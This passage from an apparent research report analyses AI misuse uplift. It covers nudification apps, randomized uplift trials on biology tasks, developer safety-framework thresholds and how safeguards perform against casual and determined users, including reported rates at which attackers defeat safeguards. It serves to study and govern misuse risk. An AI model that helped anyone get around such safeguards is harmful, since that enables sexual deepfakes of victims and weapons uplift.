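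The audit may be most useful as a baseline. In October, the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide, of which 6.3 million, or about 17 per cent, came from the EU. If enforcement works, that share should fall. The worldwide total would be a poor guide because it depends so much on which sites are counted. October's total was nearly four times Indicator's total for ten leading sites a year earlier, but almost a third lower than ISD's monthly figure for a different ten the following winter.

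### Friction and displacement

Kamachee and colleagues argue that restrictions can help even though capable models are already in circulation, because many offenders are not determined enough to look for another tool when they lose one. They therefore reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that restrictions fail because anyone can find a replacement. They compare nudification with online piracy, where one study concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Pirated copies were still available, but casual users stopped looking for them.

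The comparison with film piracy is imperfect, because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no legal way to get a fake nude of an unwilling classmate. Without a legal alternative, people seem more likely to give up than to search harder, at least when they are acting on a dare or passing curiosity. A small obstacle would stop few of the people willing to spend 40 hours on a fake, but perhaps most of those willing to spend only a minute.

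Grok is the best evidence for this view. Hundreds of thousands of images a day appeared when making one took only a single reply, and sexualised images on X became much rarer within days of the limits, even though other tools were easy to find. The evidence of displacement comes mainly from forums and model archives, where people had already invested time, skills and reputation. The closure of MrDeepFakes fits an older pattern of displacement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that the site itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. They also cite research on two 2018 US laws against sex trafficking, after which two large advertising sites closed and offshore sites gained advertisements and visitors within months.

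These findings are compatible if they describe different people. But the two groups are connected, because committed makers supply casual users and preserve the models that others build into simple tools. If a restriction doesn't stop the committed makers, a casual user it discourages today may find a new one-click service next month. Still, a re-uploaded model does not reach a 14-year-old until someone builds an interface for it, advertises it and takes payment. App stores, search engines, payment companies and social networks can interrupt those steps even if the model stays in circulation, but they have to keep doing so as new services appear.

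## Controlled trials of uplift in frontier evaluations

A controlled trial avoids the main weakness of the natural experiments by randomly assigning who gets the AI. In a human uplift trial, researchers give an AI system to some volunteers but not others, set them all the same task and compare the results. AI developers use these trials to help judge whether a new model would make it easier to build weapons. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring uplift should be standard practice in AI safety, which has relied more on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and on experts who probe a model for dangerous answers.

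### How a trial works

A typical trial has five steps:

1. Recruit volunteers with a stated level of skill. A trial of novices would turn away anyone with much relevant experience.
2. Assign them at random to use either an AI system and the web, or the web alone.
3. Set a task that stands in for the harmful one. It needs similar skills but produces something harmless.
4. Have assessors score the results without knowing which group each one came from.
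5. Compare the two groups. The difference or ratio between their average results is the estimated uplift.

The second step, random assignment, makes the comparison fair. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or determined than those who don't, so they might have done better anyway. When chance decides who uses AI, such differences tend to even out, including ones nobody thought to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation where AI use and performance rise together. That could happen without AI causing any of the improvement, for instance if the most motivated staff adopted it first.

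The 33 recommendations in the same guidance cover whether a trial measures the right thing, whether AI caused the difference, who the result applies to, how strong the statistics are and whether others can check the work. For new causal claims, the guidance recommends requiring a result that chance would produce in fewer than one in 200 trials if AI had no effect, rather than the usual one in 20.

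The uplift a trial measures also depends on what its comparison group can use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that comparison groups varied widely. Some had only a search engine, while others could use different software or ask human experts. The choice would matter just as much for nudification, because a new undressing app adds a great deal for a beginner whose alternative is photo editing but almost nothing for one who could use existing apps.

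The first well-known trials, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI in 2024, tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND compared 15 teams using models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. Two trials published in February 2026 went beyond planning on paper, and their results seem to conflict.

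### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the web, and 76 to use the web with AI tools blocked. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had objectives but no instructions. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

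The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

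Before the results were known, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12 per cent to 27 per cent. Both figures were too high. Uplift models rely heavily on such estimates, and this is one of the few cases in which anyone could check them. The researchers erred in the other direction on one of the five tasks, which people without AI found much easier than the researchers had expected.

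On that task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the web group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would occur by chance about six times in 100. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of the web group. A gap at least that large would occur by chance between two and three times in 100, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance but not the stricter one in the guidance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

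Because the separate results were so uncertain, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a modest reduction, no change or more than a doubling. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This suggests a real benefit, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

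*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for measuring progress at many points instead of asking only whether uplift occurred. In that smaller study, the AI confused volunteers considerably by giving them false details about the laboratory equipment. A success rate alone would not have shown why they had trouble.

Participants' opinions cannot replace a comparison group. Over Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, participants with access to AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

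### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and over 17 per cent with it.

Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then:

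Odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The effect is large whether measured by odds or by accuracy. An accuracy of 5 per cent gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying these by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent, which is 3.6 times the original. The 95 per cent range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy about 2.4 to 5.3 times the original.

Novices with AI scored higher than novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts who used only the web on three of the four benchmarks with expert data. However, AI systems working alone often did better than novices using AI. On one benchmark, the AI alone scored 49 per cent and novices using AI scored 25 per cent, which suggests that many novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

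On the eighth benchmark, novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suggest that this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. Errors in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected this benchmark, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, the uplift from AI depends heavily on whether the comparison group already has the right document.

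The study also randomly assigned only 47 of its 57 participants to a condition. These 47 had a science or engineering background and typically did one long task each. The other ten answered the questions for the remaining six benchmarks, switching between AI and the web from one task to the next. Switching controls for ability because it lets researchers compare each person with themselves. But most of the benchmarks depend on these ten people, who may have used what they learned from the AI in tasks they did without it.

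### Why the two results differ

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47; the other 10 alternated |
| Comparison group | Web, with AI blocked | Web, with AI forbidden |
| Time | Up to 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed all core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
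| Main result without AI | 6.6% completed all core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Estimated effect | 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
| 95% range | 0.74 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The AI models explain little of the difference, because both trials used much the same generation of them. Safeguards don't explain it either, because the laboratory group gained less even though its models had no filters, while the computer-based group's models had safeguards. Nearly 90 per cent of AI users in the computer-based study gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, though users can run into refusals without mentioning them.

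The most likely reason is the kind of work involved. In the computer-based trial, a novice could submit an AI system's answer as the finished product. In the laboratory, people had to carry out advice carefully by hand and notice when it was wrong. AI working alone scored well on the computer-based tasks, which supports this explanation because it shows that much of that work needed no human contribution.

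The laboratory trial also set a harder test, because participants had to complete three tasks to count as successful. Suppose AI raised the chance of success on each task from 40 to 50 per cent. The chance of completing all three would then rise from 6.4 to 12.5 per cent. In groups of about 76, that would mean roughly five successes without AI and ten with it. Chance could easily produce or erase a gap of that size, so a real doubling could have gone unnoticed.

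The results may also be closer than they appear from the headlines. When converted from odds, the computer-based trial's range for accuracy starts at about 2.4, which is within the laboratory trial's range for a typical task. The two measures are not equivalent, but the trials don't contradict each other.

Making a fake nude with an app is more like the computer-based work than the laboratory work, because the AI produces the finished image. The modest laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to harms in which AI does the whole job.

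### How developers turn uplift into a threshold

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards or limits on release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Amazon's framework uses the phrase "material uplift", which has the same problem unless someone attaches a number to it.

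*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used. The table shows each company's lower threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's latest entry comes from its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.

| Company | What would cross the threshold | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 |
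| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 | Treated as crossed for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to people with low to medium resources causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not crossed by Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 |

None of these thresholds specifies how large a difference between two groups in a trial would be enough to cross it. OpenAI took the sensible precaution of treating GPT-5 as having crossed its threshold in 2025 while stating that it lacked definitive evidence, so no trial result settled the question. Anthropic's policy also does not name the test results that would show a model had crossed a threshold. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed two uplift trials alongside expert probing and automated tests, so trials are one input to a broader judgement.

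Whether a model crosses Anthropic's higher biological threshold can depend heavily on how the threshold is interpreted. It covers models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause catastrophes far worse than past ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had said in April that the threshold, read literally, did not match the risk it was meant to capture, and that it would probably revise the wording.

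OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 can detect gains that a comparison with whatever else is available would miss. If each new model is measured only against the previous one, a series of small gains may never cross a threshold even though the total gain is large. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. A fixed baseline avoids the problem, but it also counts help that people could already get from older models.

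Gupta and colleagues set numerical thresholds for Amazon. They count uplift as material if the improvement is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and equals at least a tenth of the scale. Both conditions must hold when people write a plan from scratch with AI and when they use AI to improve a plan they wrote without it.

The trial tested an unreleased model with 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts rated the participants' written plans without knowing who had used AI. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model was below the company's thresholds in a further test.

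A published number lets outsiders check whether a company followed its own rule, but a fixed share of the scale is an awkward measure for rare events. If experts raised their estimate of a plan's chance of success from 1 to 9 per cent, the gain would be too small to count as material, even though success would be nine times as likely. A rise from 60 to 70 per cent would count, although it increases the chance of success by only a sixth. For catastrophic harm, the rise from 1 to 9 per cent could matter more.

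### Whether the frameworks cover fake nudes

Synthetic intimate imagery appears to fall outside the frameworks because they concentrate on other harms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the policies of 12 developers as of April 2026 and found that nearly all set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the risks that the main companies track are cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks had almost no process for identifying risks not already on their lists.

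This focus is defensible, since the frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. California's frontier AI law similarly defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A million fake nudes made by different people would probably not qualify, because each case would be a separate incident.

That leaves fake nudes to ordinary product policy, such as OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2 and X's limits on Grok. The version of xAI's safety framework that Zhang reviewed is dated 31 December 2025, the day Musk posted the bikini picture. Product rules can work well, but a developer can apparently meet its safety framework's commitments without estimating how many people would use a new image editor to make fake nudes.

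### What a trial holds fixed

Trials isolate the effect of AI by keeping everything else the same for both groups. With nudification tools, some of the most important changes were in things that a trial keeps the same.

In a controlled trial, researchers decide how many people attempt the task. Amazon's team invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable results. Those figures reflect the team's recruitment, so they are not evidence of whether an easier tool would attract more offenders.

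Participants' motives are artificial too. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Amazon's volunteers received a one-page profile of an invented attacker, including life history and reasons for the attack, and wrote their plans from the attacker's point of view. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that volunteers' motives and incentives differ systematically from those of real attackers. The problem is at least as serious for fake nudes, because paying participants cannot reproduce the motive of a teenager acting on a dare.

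Controlled trials also fix the time available. Hong and colleagues' participants could work for up to 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. On average, they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Thirteen of the 77 people with AI and 12 of the 76 without it either left early or missed too many sessions. AI seems to have made no difference to persistence, but the participants were paid to keep coming. Someone working alone and unpaid might well give up sooner, and might persist for longer if AI helped them past the first obstacle.

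This limits what a trial can contribute to an uplift model. Hong and colleagues plotted the share of each group that had succeeded by each day of the trial. The result is close to a time-cost curve, but not exact, because people worked on several tasks at once. The trial provides no comparable evidence about the willingness-to-pay distribution, because payment and a timetable largely determined how long people kept going.

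Nobody in a trial risks arrest or disgrace. An ethics board approved the laboratory study, and the participants knew they were doing nothing wrong. A trial can therefore show that people are able to do something even if fear of the consequences would stop most of them from trying it outside the trial.

Finally, the researchers choose the interface through which participants use the AI. Hong and colleagues provided ordinary chatbots and four hours of training, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. A product designed for the task might have helped them much more, even with the same underlying model. A trial that gave beginners the raw Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 would probably have found much less uplift than a later trial of one-click apps.

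Technology can also change faster than researchers can run a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to new models on days 28 and 35, and newer ones existed by the time the results came out. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that randomised trials tested models about 14 months older than those in its reference group of studies. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees distinguished between how well people can use AI now and how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. A decision to release a model may depend on that later skill, which trials don't measure because they test how well people use the model now.

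### What only a trial can measure

Despite these limits, a randomized trial can show how the same kind of people would have done without AI, because it has a comparison group. Usage statistics, traffic figures and police reports lack one, however complete they are. Grok's 4.4 million images show that many people used it, but not how many of those people could have made a similar picture with another tool.

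Developers can also run a trial before they release a model, when there are no usage figures to study. For biological weapons, waiting for real cases would be indefensible, and a well-designed trial is probably the most direct evidence available of what AI adds to a novice's ability.

Some of the artificial conditions make a failure more informative. If people with pay, equipment, unfiltered AI and 156 hours rarely complete a task, most casual offenders would probably fail too. A real attempt would be harder still, because Hong and colleagues' participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The inference is weaker for a determined group with years to work, or for anyone with a better model.

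Trials are therefore most useful when the obstacle to misuse is lack of ability. That seems to be the case for the laboratory tasks, which about 19 in 20 participants could not complete even with AI. Lack of ability has not been what stops people from making fake nudes since 2019. Almost every volunteer in a trial of today's apps would succeed, so a trial comparing two apps would find almost no difference in ability.

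## What the nudification record implies for uplift models

Besides a measure of ability, an uplift model needs assumptions about how many people try, who counts as trying, which product they use, what they would have used instead and how they respond to safeguards. The nudification record is relevant to all five assumptions, though it is much better evidence about common digital crimes than about weapons.

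### Whether ease increases the number of attempts

Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed when AI makes a project easier. This assumption would have caused a large error for nudification. Image output on X rose fourteenfold within days once altering a photo took a single reply, and the number of deepfake suspects in South Korea rose about twelvefold in two years. Publicity and policing explain part of both increases, but both are hard to explain if the number of attempts stayed fixed.

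Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm that AI adds as the difference between two products:

Added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. Dividing one product by the other gives the proportional change:

Change in harm = change in attempts × change in success × change in harm per success

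In an invented example, 1,000 people a year attempt some crime, 20 per cent succeed and each success does one unit of harm. A new tool raises the success rate to 30 per cent. It may also attract newcomers, who succeed at the same rate but do three-quarters as much harm per success because they are less determined.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Average harm per success | Total harm | Added harm |
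|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 20% | 1 | 200 | – |
| After, no newcomers | 1,000 | 30% | 1 | 300 | 100 |
| After, 200 newcomers | 1,200 | 30% | 0.96 | 345 | 145 |
| After, 4,000 newcomers | 5,000 | 30% | 0.8 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The added harm is ten times as large with 4,000 newcomers as with none, even though the success rate is the same. A trial that measured the success rate exactly would not reduce this tenfold uncertainty.

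Murray and colleagues measure each factor's contribution using logarithms, which turn factors that multiply into amounts that add. By their method, the rise in attempts accounts for 72 per cent of the movement in the last row and the higher success rate for 18 per cent. The lower harm per success accounts for the other 10 per cent, in the opposite direction. In their own cyberattack models, no factor was consistently the largest contributor, so attempts will not always dominate as they do here.

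Some of the newcomers may have switched from another crime. In South Korea, up to two-thirds of the additional teenage deepfake suspects may have done so. A model that counted every newcomer as new harm would overstate the effect of AI, but assuming no change would also be wrong.

People who study weapons have independently reached the same conclusion. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that someone is less likely to try to build a biological weapon if they expect it to take a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success, than if they expect it to take three months, with a 20 per cent chance. Murray and colleagues also note that a higher success rate might attract more attackers.

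Righetti's model covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who could overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack causes an epidemic
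- the number of deaths if it does

In the main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make the virus from 1 to 11 per cent and also helps with planning. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15 to about 1 per cent. Part of that rise comes from assuming that people without specialist training would be twice as likely to try. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates gives a roughly eightfold rise in risk with that assumption and a little under fivefold without it. The number of attempts therefore matters here too, but much less than it did for fake nudes.

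### Who counts as making an attempt

Clymer and colleagues' two-week minimum for an attempt would exclude almost everyone who uses a nudification app.

The minimum looks reasonable for biological weapons. Righetti used a survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters to estimate how long science graduates would have to work to make a virus. The typical respondent put the graduates' chance of success at 0.8 per cent after three months, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. Righetti combined these answers with estimates of how long people would persist, and calculated that 85 per cent of successes would come from people who worked for at least six months. If so, leaving out anyone who stops within two weeks would make almost no difference.

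Those estimates don't account for much more capable AI. If AI cut six months of work to six weeks, the two-week minimum would still be a safe assumption, but if it cut the work to a few days, the model would miss most of the new offenders. Developers could check this by recording the fastest success in each trial as well as the average.

Speed also affects how much harm a developer can prevent after release. The imaginary company in Clymer and colleagues' paper has a month to correct a dangerous release, which is enough if each attack takes several months to prepare. The paper leaves faster misuse as an open question. The surge of Grok images on X lasted about nine days before the first limit, so a company that took a month to respond would have acted too late to prevent most of it.

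### Testing the model or the app

Most later offenders used apps that others built around models like Stable Diffusion, so a test of Stable Diffusion itself at release would not have covered the products they used. Developers may be repeating the mistake with video. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found that none mentioned testing what the model could do after users retrained it.

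Something similar is happening in cybercrime. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack.

The underlying model still matters. Users built far fewer sexual tools on the second version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on filtered data, than on the first. A test at release could have detected that difference. It would be better to test a model in the form that offenders are likely to use eventually, for instance after retraining and with a simple interface designed for the task. Testers can't foresee every such form, so they would also need to repeat the test as new products appear. If the model is open-weight, a later test can help others prepare, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

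*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives a reason to expect less of this at the frontier, which is that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced offenders. That applies to people who run the models themselves, but not to customers of an online service. Nudification sites, for example, run the models for their users, who need only a phone.

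Nudification apps exist because many people will pay for fake nudes. A service for would-be bioterrorists would have hardly any customers and would attract the police, so nobody may ever build one. The greater concern is probably a general-purpose AI agent that can carry out a long project from a simple request. A company would develop it for ordinary customers, but it could make a weapons project easier, much as nudification apps made image models easier to use.

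### The choice of baseline

Suppose that each year's new model lets 30 per cent more people commit some crime than the previous year's tools did. A developer that reacts only when a new model doubles the previous year's number would never react, even though the number would reach 3.7 times its starting level after five years.

Each new nudification tool could look minor compared with what already existed. The programmer of the 2019 app defended it by comparing it with Photoshop, and the maker of a new app today could point to hundreds of others. Comparing today's apps with the tools of 2021 shows a large improvement in quality and range, but it would miss most of the fall in the skill required, because a one-click bot had been available since 2019. A 2018 baseline would capture both changes, so the choice of baseline year can determine how much uplift is measured.

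Developers' frameworks measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares biological risk with the tools available in 2021, but Anterola and colleagues found that its thresholds for cyberattacks specify no baseline. Google DeepMind compares cyber risk with a world "without generative AI". Amazon, according to Stelling and colleagues, measures uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds, much of what a new model adds would enter Amazon's baseline within a year.

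Developers have good reason to measure uplift against a recent baseline, because they control only their own models. If people can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model may not prevent any misuse. A comparison with 2021 cannot show whether withholding it would help.

That argument holds only if people would use the alternative. Grok's users could already have visited a nudification site, but the surge came only when the tool appeared in front of them. Developers deciding whether to release a model should therefore compare against what likely offenders are doing now, which may be much less than existing tools would let them do. A comparison with an older, fixed year is still useful for deciding how much protection society needs against all the tools together, so developers could publish both comparisons.

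Either comparison is harder to make in biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed to uncertain data and the role of unwritten practical knowledge, both of which make a credible baseline hard to set.

### Safeguards that determined users can defeat

The International AI Safety Report also found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried only once would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ is roughly 0.5. Real attempts are not independent, and a casual user would probably do worse than a skilled tester unless someone had shared a method that worked.

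How much a safeguard reduces total harm depends on who causes the harm. In another invented example, 900 casual users make two fake nudes each and 100 committed users make 18 each, so each group makes 1,800. A safeguard stops 80 per cent of the casual users and none of the committed ones. The number of offenders falls by 72 per cent and the number of images by 40 per cent. A test that measured only whether an expert could defeat the safeguard would not detect either reduction.

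Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can also keep misuse from seeming normal and make it easier for the law to target people who deliberately get around them. Both effects are plausible, especially when many offenders are teenagers, but there is little direct evidence of their size.

This reasoning is weakest for catastrophes. If one determined person could kill a million people, stopping a thousand casual users might achieve almost nothing. Safeguards could still help by delaying determined people long enough that some give up or the police find them. For weapons, the useful measure is therefore how many weeks a safeguard delays a persistent and fairly skilled person. Even a safeguard that blocks over 99 per cent of all harmful requests might not delay that person for long.

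### Why weapons may be different

Making a fake nude takes one digital step, and the user sees the result within seconds. If it looks wrong, they can try another photo. A biological attack requires materials, a working laboratory and practical skill, and testing whether a virus would spread carries a high risk of detection. AI can do almost all the work of making a fake nude, but it leaves much of the work of a biological attack to the attacker.

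Motives differ even more. In Thorn's latest survey, 2 per cent of US teenagers, or 20,000 per million, admitted making a fake nude of someone else. Righetti estimates that among science graduates able to carry out an epidemic attack, 0.03 per million would try in a given year. The rates cover different periods and populations, but no adjustment could close a gap of several hundred thousand times. Many people will do something mildly tempting once it becomes easy and seems safe, but that is poor evidence of how many would attempt an act that almost everyone finds abhorrent and that carries a risk of death or life in prison.

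Easier tools might not persuade many existing terrorists to switch to biological weapons either. Righetti's review of the arguments notes that most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, that bombs are simpler, and that a spreading disease could kill their own supporters. Publicity may also have less effect than it did for Grok. Covid-19 showed the world what a virus could do, but it does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

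Epidemic harm is also concentrated in a few extreme events, so it is almost impossible to check a model against outcomes. If the annual chance of an epidemic attack were 0.15 per cent, the chance of a decade without one would be 98.5 per cent. If AI raised the annual chance to 1.05 per cent, that would fall only to 90 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but ten years without an attack would be little evidence either way. By contrast, an error in the assumed number of people making fake nudes would show up in web traffic within months.

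Finally, nudification is a convenient example because it spread. Suppose people had warned about 20 kinds of AI misuse and only two became common. Studying just those two would suggest that easier tools always bring in many offenders. But DALL-E 2, for example, was easy to use, and there is no known large-scale sexual misuse of it. A fair estimate of how often ease of use leads to widespread misuse would have to include every kind of misuse people warned about, including those that never became common.

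These objections rule out copying any number from nudification into a model of biological risk, but they don't justify assuming that the number of attempts is fixed. Righetti notes that no terrorist is known to have successfully used an infectious disease and that many people attribute this to the difficulty, so difficulty may be deterring a few people who would otherwise try. Even a few more attempts would matter, because one success could kill millions.

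Researchers disagree about how far lessons from one kind of misuse apply to another. Kamachee and colleagues use the image models of 2022 to predict the misuse of video models, a modest extrapolation because many of the users, motives and websites are the same. Kapoor and colleagues assessed each kind of misuse separately and reached opposite conclusions about intimate imagery and software flaws. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons, and called for analysis of every step from idea to attack. That conclusion is out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated newer models as having crossed their lower biological thresholds, but analyzing every step is still good advice because help with one step matters less if another remains very difficult.

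Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also analysed terrorism on its own, estimating separately how AI would affect the number of attempts, their chance of success and the severity of an attack. They judged that AI help with planning was likely to increase attempts and their chance of success, while physical barriers would limit severity. They assessed only the direction of these effects and warn readers not to assume that the effects are large.

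### Cyberattacks and fraud as intermediate cases

Some crimes share features with both making a fake nude and starting an epidemic. One is phishing, a kind of fraud in which someone sends messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords.

| | Fake nude | Phishing | Ransomware | Epidemic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work required | One digital step | Writing messages and using what victims send | Several digital steps, all of which must succeed | Laboratory work, materials and release |
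| Feedback | Seconds | Hours or days | Days or weeks | Very little before release |
| Motive | Sexual or social, fairly common | Money, common | Money, but newcomers may lack contacts | Mass killing, extremely rare |
| Harm | Many separate victims | Many fairly small losses | Fewer and larger losses | A few extreme events |

If the lesson about attempts depends on how easy and tempting a crime is, AI should increase the volume of phishing more than the volume of skilled attacks. Murray and colleagues' models fit this pattern. They define volume uplift as:

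Volume uplift = (attackers × attacks per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attacks per attacker, without AI)

The largest estimated increases were for amateur phishing and data breaches by low-skilled attackers, while the estimated volume of espionage by the most capable states fell. The estimated number of attackers using ransomware against small businesses rose, but the number targeting large companies hardly changed. Most of these estimates came from a language model, which may have reproduced the common view that AI helps amateurs most. They show that the idea is plausible, but attack records would have to confirm it.

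Fraud and cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to collect those records, though the records would be incomplete. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues instead base their model on a global estimate of about $500 billion a year. That estimate includes spending on defence, and the true figure could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Their calculation lets AI increase both the number of attacks and their chance of success, but keeps the harm per successful attack fixed. They chose illustrative values for most of the other inputs. When they tried the same method on biological risk, they found too little evidence to propose a threshold.

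Physical attacks can increase quickly too. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022. AI was not the cause, and the cartels already had money, organisation and a motive for violence. The figures are evidence of how fast people with a strong motive can adopt a cheap new weapon, but not of whether having an easy-to-use weapon creates the motive.

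### Proposals for better measurement

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose that every uplift study compare three conditions: people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Testing AI alone shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its answer. The main measure is an uplift ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

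A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with AI. If nobody succeeds without AI but someone does with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has made something possible that wasn't before.

The ratio is easy to understand but unreliable when successes are rare. If one person in 77 succeeded with AI and none in 76 succeeded without it, the ratio would be infinite, although chance could easily produce that result. The ratio also depends heavily on which tools the comparison group can use, as does any other measure of uplift.

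Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies to be large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect. The laboratory trial of novices fell far short of this. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer lenient corrections for testing many measures at once, because missing a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Other guidance on AI trials recommends a stricter standard before anyone claims a new causal effect. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes, since a scientist can wait for stronger evidence, while a developer about to release a model has to act on the evidence it has.

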